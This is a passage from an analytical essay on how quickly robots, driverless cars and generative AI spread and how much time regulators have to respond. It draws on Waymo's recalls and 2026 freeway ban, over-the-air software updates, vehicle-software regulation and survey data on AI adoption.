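The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that robots will be reliable enough. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, Lee estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Six years earlier, he had written that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not widespread.

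The number of robots in use depends heavily on how long they last. Steady production of 10 million a year would lead to 100 million in use if each robot lasted ten years, but only 10 million if each lasted one year. If each one failed after a week and nobody repaired it, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any time.

Cotra thinks that poor control software holds humanoids back more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder estimates that only a third of the tasks in an automated industrial economy need movement and manual dexterity. About half of that manual work is in factories, where engineers can redesign the job to suit a machine. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, manage to farm and weld. But maintenance and repair make up 18% of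 the manual work, and Binder considers these jobs particularly hard to automate. Lee's objection is strongest for these jobs, because a growing number of unreliable robots would need more and more human mechanics.

Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That would be more than four doublings, enough to raise humanoid production from 10 million a year to 200 million. This assumes that displaced workers can retrain as mechanics about as fast as the robots arrive.

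It is also unclear who would buy so many robots. Another of Binder's readers asked how an economy could keep doubling when nobody wants a new car every other day. Some replied that countries and firms might keep building to compete with each other, including in arms races. Binder likewise expects competitors to reinvest most of what they make. Demand for the first few hundred million robots depends less on such competition than on whether the robots work well, since employers already pay billions of people to do physical jobs. Todd expects much lower demand if early robots are clumsy, except in places such as warehouses, where the work doesn't need human dexterity.

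Regulation could also slow the expansion, though Binder doubts that it could stop it, because factories would move to a neighboring state if one American state banned the robots, and a country that refused them would fall behind countries that accepted them. That argument concerns total world output, and a national safety agency can still keep untested robots out of its own country's workplaces, however many are made abroad. Most humanoids currently come from China, which had about 78% of shipments in the first half of 2026 by IDC's count and 97% by the Chinese industry's. Other countries can therefore control most of their supply by restricting imports, and some governments have started to do so. In 2026 IFR published a notice about restrictions by the US Federal Communications Commission on advanced robotic devices made abroad.

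## Driverless cars and software updates to machines in use

Driverless taxis are the best-documented case so far of physical AI spreading under regulation. Google began testing self-driving cars in 2009, and the project later became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Seventeen years after testing began, Waymo has about 4,500 cars, or roughly one for every 63,000 vehicles registered in the United States.

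Driverless cars have spread very slowly, which gives regulators more time, but a software update can quickly change the cars already in use. In June 2026, Waymo took 13 days to change how 3,871 of its cars drive.

### From test drives to fares

When Google started working on self-driving cars, no American state had a law on them. California passed one in 2012 and now splits permission between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares.

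| What the permit allowed in California | Agency | When Waymo (or Google) got it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | September 2014 |
| Testing with nobody at the wheel | DMV | October 2018 |
| Public service with a safety driver | DMV | September 2021 |
| Fares with a safety driver | Utilities commission | February 2022 |
| Free rides with no driver | Utilities commission | November 2022 |
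| Fares with no driver | Utilities commission | August 2023 |

Arizona required little more than a written statement that the cars could obey traffic law and stop safely if something failed. Waymo began charging for rides with safety drivers around Phoenix in December 2018, and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. It began charging for driverless rides in California almost three years later. California's permit requirements explain only part of that gap, because San Francisco is also harder to drive in.

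Waymo doesn't regularly publish the size of its fleet, but its recalls give a rough count. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety agency, covers 1,212 cars running software from before November 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed seven months later, covers 3,067 cars running software from before a November 2025 release. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the latest recalls cover 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet.

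| Year | Cars, from recalls | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 444 | Over 10,000 |
| 2024 | 1,212 | 150,000 |
| 2025 | 3,067 | About 450,000 |
| 2026 | 4,488 | Over 500,000 |

The ride figures are Waymo's own, except the 2025 figure, which comes from an investor's letter, and the 2026 figure, which comes from *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The fleet grew about 2.5-fold in the year to late 2025 and only 1.5-fold in the year after. At the slower rate, driverless taxis would reach 1% of American vehicles in about 17 years, but it would take a little over nine if the fleet doubled every year.

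Driverless taxis make up a larger share of miles driven than of cars, because a taxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car. But the share of miles is still small. Waymo's cars drive roughly 4 million miles a week, or about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive.

### The freeway ban

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo tested on California freeways for years before it began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April 2026 when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents, then wrote new software, installed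 it on every affected car between 16 and 29 June, and resumed freeway rides.

The new software did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo sent out another update on 6 November, and that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later. Another car tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

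On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The restriction applies to both its deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been offering them in five metropolitan areas. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

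California's response came seven months after the first incidents in April and two days after the last ones in November. The quickest of the older federal rules, for microwave ovens, took about four years. California could move so fast because the cars already needed a permit, so the DMV only had to narrow it rather than write a rule.

The DMV had done something similar in 2023, when it suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise soon took all its driverless cars off American roads.

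The small size of the fleet probably made both decisions easier. Waymo's passengers could still take a slower route through the city or call another taxi. A state that barred several million commuters' cars from the freeway would face a much angrier public. California also had no power outside the state, and Waymo itself chose to end freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

### 271 million miles

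Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the closed-lane incidents, and its general safety record is good. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compared all their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would probably have had over the same distance in the same five metropolitan areas. The cars had 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025. That 82% reduction is too large to be due to chance.

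The human figure comes from police crash reports and traffic data. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues described the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside group funded by insurers, has since reached a similar result. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

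There is less evidence about the worst crashes. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. In the figures to March 2026, the reduction was 94%, with about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 50, a difference of 47. Deaths alone are too rare for a useful comparison, because at the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over the whole distance.

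According to Waymo's description of its data to the end of 2025, the human benchmark covers surface streets, so the comparison gives a regulator little help in judging whether the cars are safe on freeways. The record also averages the performance of many versions of the software. A person who has driven well for 20 years will probably drive much the same next week, but a car's driving may change with its next software update.

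### How an ability reaches machines already in use

Tesla gave an early demonstration with cars that people already owned. In October 2014 it began fitting its Model S with a forward camera, a radar and a ring of ultrasonic sensors. A year later it sent those cars a software release called Autopilot, which let them steer within a lane and change lanes while the driver supervised. Only owners who had paid for the option could use it, but they needed no new equipment. The process has four steps:

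1. A manufacturer sells machines with more sensing, movement and computing power than their current software uses.
2. The machines spread slowly, as machines do, because people have to buy them.
3. Engineers develop a new ability and test it on a few machines.
4. The manufacturer sends the software to every compatible machine over the network, at almost no cost per machine.

The number of machines in use grows along something like a logistic curve, but a software update takes a new ability from almost none of the compatible machines to all of them within days or weeks. Waymo's June update, for example, took 13 days to change the software on all the affected cars, which had received their driving systems over 50 months, from March 2022 to May 2026.

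Counting the people who use an ability gives a regulator no warning before a software update spreads it to more machines. To know how far a new ability could spread next month, the regulator would have to know how many machines could run it.

The size of a fleet matters as well as the speed of a software update. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers paying attention. If two million cars each used a feature for three miles a day, they would cover 6 million miles daily and pass Waymo's 271 million miles in about 45 days.

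The number of crashes that a faulty feature causes before somebody stops it is roughly

crashes = k + N·m·r·D

Here k is the number of crashes it takes to notice the fault, N is the number of cars, m is the miles each car drives with the feature per day, r is the number of extra crashes per mile, and D is the number of days between noticing the fault and stopping it. Suppose the fault causes one extra crash every 10 million miles and it takes five crashes to notice. Two million cars would produce those five crashes in a little over eight days. There would be about 13 crashes in all if the manufacturer then needed two weeks to switch the feature off, and more than 500 if it needed 28 months.

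Manufacturers usually release software to a few machines first, which catches common faults but is much less likely to catch rare ones. If software with the same fault went to only 1% of the cars, the five crashes would take more than two years to happen. No company would wait that long, so a rare fault is likely to go unnoticed until after the full release.

### Recalls without a garage

The network that delivers software updates to cars can also deliver safety fixes. An ordinary recall depends on owners taking their cars to a dealer, and many never do. Tesla began sending its Autopilot fix within days of the December 2023 recall. The refrigerator law of 1956, by contrast, could not change the refrigerators already in people's kitchens.

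Waymo has an even easier job because it owns all its cars and doesn't have to notify anyone else. It often finishes a repair before it files the recall.

| Problem | Cars | Software change | Recall filed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | November 2024 | May 2025 | No further recall for this |
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | November 2025 | December 2025 | Federal inquiry into whether the fix failed |
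| Driving into flooded roads | 3,791 | Temporary limits by 20 April 2026 | May 2026 | Full remedy still in development when filed |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 16 to 29 June 2026 | July 2026 | Eleven more closed-lane incidents |
| Misreading police directing traffic | 4,488 | 6 November 2026 | November 2026 | Too early to know |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway driving switched off | November 2026 | No full remedy by 30 November |

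A fix that is installed quickly may not work. After a software release on 20 August 2025, a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus might set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo replaced that software in November. A year later, Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that federal investigators were asking whether the replacement had failed, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Within five months of Tesla's recall, the same federal agency also opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's update was adequate, because updated cars were still crashing.

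Waymo handled flooded roads and closed lanes more crudely, by using software to restrict where its cars could go. For a safety regulator, the speed of such restrictions may be the most useful thing about updates. Engineers may need months to teach a car to recognise a closed lane, but a company can keep every car off the freeway almost at once. The temporary restriction did not close the flooding case, because NHTSA still required Waymo to describe a permanent remedy.

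Software updates speed up only the later stages of a regulatory response. Federal investigators opened their inquiry into Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles, and the recall came 28 months later. Owners started receiving the update almost immediately. Nearly all the delay came from the agency's work of gathering evidence and deciding what to demand.

### Do updates leave regulators behind?

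Liu's warning that software updates could come faster than each sector's agency can respond depends on robot makers sharing the same models. Earlier industrial robots ran programs written for one machine and one job, so an improvement in one factory rarely helped another. Liu points to newer designs in which one general model can handle perception, planning and control for different robot bodies and tasks. An improvement to that model might change warehouse, hospital and delivery robots in the same month, even though a different agency regulates each type.

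Software updates can clearly outpace regulation in a narrow sense, because a manufacturer can change thousands or millions of machines in days, faster than any legislature or agency writes a rule. Waymo's school bus fault and Tesla's first Autopilot release both reached cars on the road before any American regulator had reviewed the new software.

Driverless cars give less support to the broader claim that important new abilities will arrive through software updates before regulators can deal with them. Waymo tested its cars on freeways for years before opening freeway rides to the public in five of its service areas, although it could in principle have switched on freeway driving everywhere at once. The slow step was making sure the software worked, and the cars' mistakes in 2026 suggest that Waymo still moved a little too early. A company that is liable for every crash and could lose its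 permit has strong reasons to hold an update back.

Tesla's experience also raises doubt about whether anyone can tell when machines are physically ready for a new ability. In October 2016, Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware they needed to drive themselves fully. In January 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, conceded that cars with an older computer would first need a new one, at least for owners who had paid for the feature. Millions of cars that supposedly needed only a software update were therefore still subject to the delay of replacing physical equipment.

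Perlo and colleagues expected software to shorten the time available to govern robots, because improvements would depend less on human work. But they noted in 2025 that companies were only slowly pairing the new AI models for robots with hardware good enough to use them.

Liu worries that central control makes responsibility hard to assign, because the company controlling a model may be far from the factory or town where its effects appear. But central control also makes a dangerous behaviour easier to stop, because one company can reach every machine. A regulator could not have got 4,488 independently owned and programmed cars all off the freeway by restricting one firm's permit. Central control helps in this way only if the company cooperates and owners cannot run other software.

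### Which machines could change overnight

A software update can only use the hardware a machine already has. The table gives a rough judgement of how much new software could add to the main kinds of machine now in use. The robot numbers come from the production and shipment figures given earlier.

| Machine | Number | What software could add | What the body often lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with camera-based driver assistance | Millions in use | Longer stretches without the driver's help | Backup steering and brakes, enough computing power |
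| Industrial robots | 5 million in use | Better performance at a job they already do | Cameras, touch sensors, adaptable grippers |
| Vacuum cleaners and other wheeled robots | 33 million made in 2025 | Better navigation, surveillance of a home | Arms |
| Drones | 16 million made in 2025 | Flying and following people without a pilot | Battery life, lifting power |
| Humanoids | Over 50,000 shipped since the start of 2025 | New manual jobs | Reliable hands |

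Cars and drones come closest to being both numerous and physically capable. Both can move fast enough to hurt someone, and many have cameras and can receive new software. Industrial robots are also numerous, but most stand in one place with a tool made for one task, so a better AI model would not enable a welding arm to do other work.

Humanoids have the most adaptable bodies but are the least numerous, so an update today could not change much. That will not last if sales keep doubling every eight months. A regulator might reasonably ignore a robot bought to dance at shows, but if its hands are good enough, an update could let it lift patients or cook. People would already have bought the robots for harmless uses, so the slow part of diffusion would be over before anyone had a reason to write rules for the dangerous uses.

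### Approving software that keeps changing

How far software updates can get ahead of regulators depends partly on whether they need approval. In the United States, car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they generally don't need permission to release new software. The federal agency acts after the release, through investigations and recalls. In California, a company also needs the DMV's approval to extend its driverless service to new areas or kinds of road, but within those limits it can usually change how the cars drive without asking.

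Europe, Japan and several other places follow United Nations Regulation 156 on vehicle software, which took effect in 2021. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates and keep a record of which software each vehicle has. Before releasing an update, it must check whether the update affects anything the authorities approved when they first allowed the model to be sold. If so, the manufacturer must get the approval extended before sending the update out.

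This slows the release of new abilities, as intended, but it can also slow repairs. A rule that treated every change alike would have delayed the software meant to keep Waymo's cars off flooded roads. It makes more sense to let companies restrict a machine at once and to demand evidence before they let it do more. Some updates, however, both repair a machine and let it do more. Waymo's June release made the cars better at recognising construction zones and also put them back on the freeway.

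Testing is the harder problem. With ordinary machinery, an inspector can approve a design and check that later units match it. A small change to a learned driving system may alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the change, so a thorough check means repeating much of the original testing. Companies can do a lot of this in simulation, but their tests can miss problems, as Waymo's presumably did with the construction-zone software.

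The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires a new safety assessment after a "substantial modification", explicitly including changes made by software. But its definition covers only modifications that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. This leaves a gap, because a robot maker that planned from the start to add abilities through updates could argue that its original assessment already covered them. Whether that argument works will depend on how much detail the authorities expect in the original assessment, when the maker may not yet know what the robot will be able to do.

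## How fast purely digital capabilities spread

A chatbot runs on a phone or laptop, which most people in rich countries already own, whereas a software update can give a car a new ability only after somebody has bought the car. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by August 2024 about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Television, the fastest-spreading appliance in the earlier table, took about four years to go from 10% of American homes to 50%.

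That 40% includes people who use AI very rarely. Firms have adopted it more slowly than individuals, and it saves only a small share of working hours. But within a year of the release of the world's best model, members of the public can usually run one that is as good. A regulator could therefore have anywhere from a few months to about a decade, depending on whether a harm grows with the number of users, how much they use AI, or how many people could get it if they wanted it.

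### People who use it

The best-known estimates come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), based on a series of nationally representative surveys. By late 2024, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Measured from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI had spread through workplaces faster than the personal computer, and through the population faster than either the personal computer or the internet.

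In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores how many hours people use each technology and how much PCs used to cost. They think generative AI may even have spread more slowly, depending on the measure. They are right that the two technologies differ in these ways. But the cost of a PC is a large part of why generative AI could spread faster, since people had already spent decades buying the computers and connections it runs on. The comparison gives regulators a rough idea of how much time they lose when people don't have to buy new hardware to use a technology.

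Adoption has continued to grow, but at a more ordinary pace. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) puts the share of adults using generative AI at 54.6%, ten percentage points higher than a year earlier. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts it at 62% of American adults in May 2026. Nearly 90% of those users reported using it every week, but only a quarter, or about one adult in six, reported using it every day.

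Microsoft's estimate for the United States is only half as high. *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 31.3% of working-age Americans used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 17.8% of working-age people worldwide and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft extrapolates from data its own software collects, adjusting for devices that run other companies' systems and for people without internet access. The surveys instead ask people whether they use AI.

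The surveys are probably closer to the truth about the level of use in the United States. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its online survey's figures for ChatGPT closely match those from a survey that sampled postal addresses at random and included people who were offline. Microsoft's method is more useful for comparing countries because it is the same everywhere. Microsoft found that 27.5% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI, compared with 15.4% in the South, and that the gap was widening.

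Physical goods still affect how fast AI spreads in poorer countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many people there would need a device or an internet connection before they could use a chatbot.

### Firms that use it

The published figures for the United States range from 2% to 78%, mostly because they count different things.

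| Measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 62% | May 2026 |
| Working-age people who use it, by Microsoft's estimate | 31% | Early 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers who used it daily in the past week | 12% | November 2025 |
| Firms that use AI, counting each firm once | 25% | Late October 2026 |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 |
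| Working hours that generative AI saves | 2.2% | Early 2026 |

The figure for firms comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of them had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% had (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the figure rose to over 17%. By early October 2026 it was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

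The bureau then changed the question again because an executive order had renamed the technology. The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference to the results.

In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) attributes much of the gap between the AI adoption figures of 18% for firms at the end of 2025 and 78% for workers to firm size. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1% of firms but employ more than half of workers, and they use AI the most.

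But firm size explains only part of the gap. When the Census Bureau weighted its results by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the share rose from 18% to 32%, which covers less than a quarter of the gap. The rest probably comes from who answers the surveys and what they count as AI use. Executives may know about uses that the person filling in a Census form does not, or they may count trivial ones. Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

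Other counts of AI use by businesses also depend on the sample. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp paid for AI in September 2026. That is twice the Census share, even though Ramp's figure excludes free tools.

### How fast the curves are rising

The series differ less in their growth rates than in their adoption levels. Two points from each are enough to fit the logistic curve used earlier, assuming that everyone eventually adopts. The last column shows the level adoption would have reached if a regulator had noticed a risk at 1% adoption and needed five years to get a rule obeyed.

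| Group | Recent growth | Years from 10% to 90% | Adoption when the five-year rule arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults under 65 | 44.6% to 54.6% in a year | 11 | 7% |
| Working-age people worldwide | 16.3% to 17.8% in a quarter | 10 | 8% |
| American firms | 17.3% to 24.6% in 46 weeks | 9 | 11% |
| British firms | 16% to 32% in a year | 5 | 48% |

Three of the four rates are two or three times as fast as the spread of electric motors through American factories, which took about 31 years. They still leave enough time for a regulator who starts early. The British rate leaves much less. It comes from *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) and depends on just two rounds of a government survey. The second round, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), covered 3,503 businesses between January and April, so sampling error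 is unlikely to explain the doubling in adoption. But two rounds cannot show whether that pace will last.

The fitted curve greatly understates how quickly individuals began using AI. At the rate in the table, use among American adults would have taken more than ten years to rise from 1% to 40%. It took less than two, because a free product appeared and millions of people tried it within months. Use by firms has grown more steadily, as the rise from 3.7% to about 10% under the Census Bureau's old question wording implies nearly the same speed as the growth under the new wording. Regulators had almost no governance window after 2022 for risks from ordinary people talking to chatbots, but they have had several years for risks from how firms use AI.

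Lower ceilings would shorten these times. If only 80% of American adults ever use generative AI, their 11 years become eight.

### Hours of work

Most firms that use AI make limited use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of them used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

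American workers' use of generative AI is growing but still modest. In late 2024, 27% had used it for work in the past week. By the second quarter of 2026, the share was nearly four in ten, according to the writer Dror Poleg. Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* estimates that generative AI saved 1.6% of all working hours in early 2025 and 2.2% a year later. At that rate, the hours saved would double in about two and a half years.

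A few occupations are changing much faster. Among American scientists, the share of working hours in which generative AI helped rose from 3.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. The share was 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026, so the series is noisy, probably because the survey includes few scientists.

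Bick, Blandin and colleagues call current AI adoption "widespread but shallow". They asked workers which of their ten most important tasks they did with AI. Adoption rates were above 20% in four out of five occupations, but no task exceeded 70%, so people doing nearly the same work differ a lot in whether they use AI.

Their data also show that people who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks, and that those whose job includes a task suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. This may be because the first use is the hard one to learn. If so, people can keep using AI for more tasks for years after the number of users levels off, without anyone buying anything, and an agency that only counted firms would miss this growth.

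### How long the best models stay exclusive

Toner's adaptation buffer depends on when people can gain access to a capability, not on how many use it. The developer of a closed model can refuse to serve a customer, but nobody can deny that customer the capability once a comparable open-weight model is released.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on an index that combines many benchmarks, and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the older closed model. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

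The true lag may be somewhat longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their makers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Leading companies also sometimes hold back their most capable models, which the index cannot include. Holding a model back adds to the time before the public has an equivalent, but regulators benefit from the extra time only if the company tells them what the model can do.

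The best open-weight models are too large for most home computers, so Epoch AI also looked at models that can run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500. In August 2025, the best of these were about six months behind the world's best models on a composite index, seven on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12 on a ranking by users' preferences. The lag is probably longer in practice, because developers often optimise small models for particular benchmarks. These lags are measured from the world's best models, so the four-month lag for open-weight models should not be added to them.

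Suppose a new model alarms a regulator, who then needs five years to get a rule obeyed. If these lags hold, models with similar general ability will have been running on home computers for at least four of those years. Even a four-year response, like the one to microwave ovens, would be far too slow to take effect before such models reached home computers.

Most people don't need to download a model, because a company hosts it and they use it through a browser. A new user needs only an account, and the company can in principle accept a million new users in a day if it has enough spare computing power.

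### Chips, data centres and power

The supply of spare computing power limits how fast digital capabilities can spread. Every answer takes time on a chip that someone has to make, house and power. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and list energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI's progress before 2030.

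These limits probably restrict how intensively AI is used much more than how many people use it. An executive who spends an hour and a half a week with AI uses very little of a data centre's capacity. An AI agent, a system that carries out a long task with little supervision, could run all 168 hours of the week, or 112 times as long. The difference in computing is probably even larger, since a chatbot does nothing while its user reads and types. A company could therefore serve many occasional users with the capacity it would need to automate far fewer jobs.

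As with robots, physical construction limits how fast software that does whole jobs can spread through the economy. Each new customer signs up online, but companies have to build enough data centres to serve them all. If capacity ran short, providers would presumably raise prices, which would deter a firm planning to automate a department long before it deterred someone who needed AI for an afternoon.

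The graphics card's memory also limits the size of the model it can run. Epoch calculated that the most capable gaming card of 2025 could hold a model with about 40 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) if the model handled only about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once. Those tokens take up 6.6 of the card's 29.8 gibibytes of memory. Some models now write 20,000 tokens before they finish, which takes about 15 gibibytes and leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Home computers may therefore be further behind on long tasks than on short test questions.

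Physical limits on any given ability also weaken over time. The six-to-12-month lag shows that developers keep getting last year's performance from much smaller models. A chip shortage would hold back the newest abilities most and do little to limit those of models people can already run at home.

### Where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly even when it is free software, partly because organisations keep much of their knowledge in employees' heads, so each organisation may have to discover for itself how to use AI. They expect adoption to be slower still in work where an error could ruin somebody's life.

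One of their examples is software that predicts what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a parent will mistreat a child. Of the about 50 such uses they listed, most relied on simple, decades-old statistical formulas, and none used transformers, the kind of model behind modern chatbots.

A tool for predicting sepsis shows why hospitals might be cautious. The American health software company Epic found it highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. This input was an excellent predictor in past records because the doctor had already spotted the illness, but it was useless for warning doctors who had not.

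They also compare games with driving. The AI system AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through experience, but developers could only let them drive a little more freely each time, and the process took over two decades.

These examples are better evidence about caution than about how much time regulators have. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation, such as the American approval process for medical devices, often enforces the slow pace. Where existing rules cause the delay, nobody can count on the same delay in a field that has no rules yet. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar conclusion and argue that governments should regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear. Their example is the stock market crash of May 2010, which lasted minutes and was probably caused partly by automated trading.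 Regulators responded with new limits on trading.

The 2026 data fit their argument when broken down by task. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found the lowest AI adoption in manual work and work dealing directly with people or equipment, some of which concerns care or safety. Office clerks also used AI less than researchers had predicted from the nature of clerical work, possibly because of privacy and compliance rules. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) links differences in adoption between the United States and Europe to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI.

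Whole industries do not fit this pattern so neatly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that about 34% of finance and insurance firms were using AI in May 2026, compared with 14% of retailers, whose mistakes are usually less serious. AI use in health care and social assistance businesses was also slightly above the national average in October. But a clinic can use AI to write letters and send bills without using it for diagnosis, so the number of clinics using AI is a very poor measure of the risk to patients.

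### AI that helps with its own adoption

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their comparison of AI to the PC. It argues that AI may be more like search engines, social media and smartphones, which took years to spread, not decades. It also argues that surveys of adults leave out businesses that connect their own software directly to an AI model, and probably miss the heaviest users.

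Its most serious objection concerns software. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that turning a model into a useful product takes a lot of ordinary programming, sometimes a million lines of code. But AI now does much of that programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had by then written about 90% of its own code.

This objection would be stronger if AI could help with its own adoption. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to redesign their buildings to get the most from electric motors. An AI system might do some of the equivalent work by reading a firm's records, writing the software that connects it to the firm's other systems and teaching the staff to use it. A system that could do a whole job might need even less preparation, because a firm does not usually reorganise itself when it hires an accountant.

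In McKinsey's survey for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because AI tools could help it build its own. Among organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. This is a problem for the critics' argument, because a small firm without a software department should gain the most from AI that handles its own installation. So far, only the firms that already had engineers and money are speeding up. A consultancy's survey is not strong evidence, since respondents decide what counts as expanding, but the Census Bureau also found that AI use grew between December 2025 and May 2026 only among firms with at least 20 employees.

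AI has come closest to doing whole jobs in programming, and employers still want programmers. Microsoft reports that programmers worldwide uploaded code changes 78% more often in early 2026 than a year before, while the number of software developers employed in the United States rose by about 4%. Tabarrok notes that across all industries, 2.0% of firms reported in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had reduced their employment, and 2.3% reported that it had increased it. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.6% and 2.8%.

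However, surveys could easily miss the start of a faster phase. They record the hours that workers report using AI, so an agent that works overnight adds nothing to the total. The usual measures of depth would therefore undercount the kind of use that the critics expect. If such agents became common, the first clear sign in the statistics might be a later change in employment or output.

On the evidence so far, Narayanan and Kapoor have been right about how fast AI is changing most work. Their critics concede that they might be "completely right about diffusion" and are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. The critics have the stronger argument about software, where a programmer can run the code and see within minutes whether it works. AI can speed up that kind of adoption a great deal. It can do less to shorten a trial in which doctors have to wait to see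 whether patients recover, although more reliable AI would give hospitals fewer reasons to hesitate.

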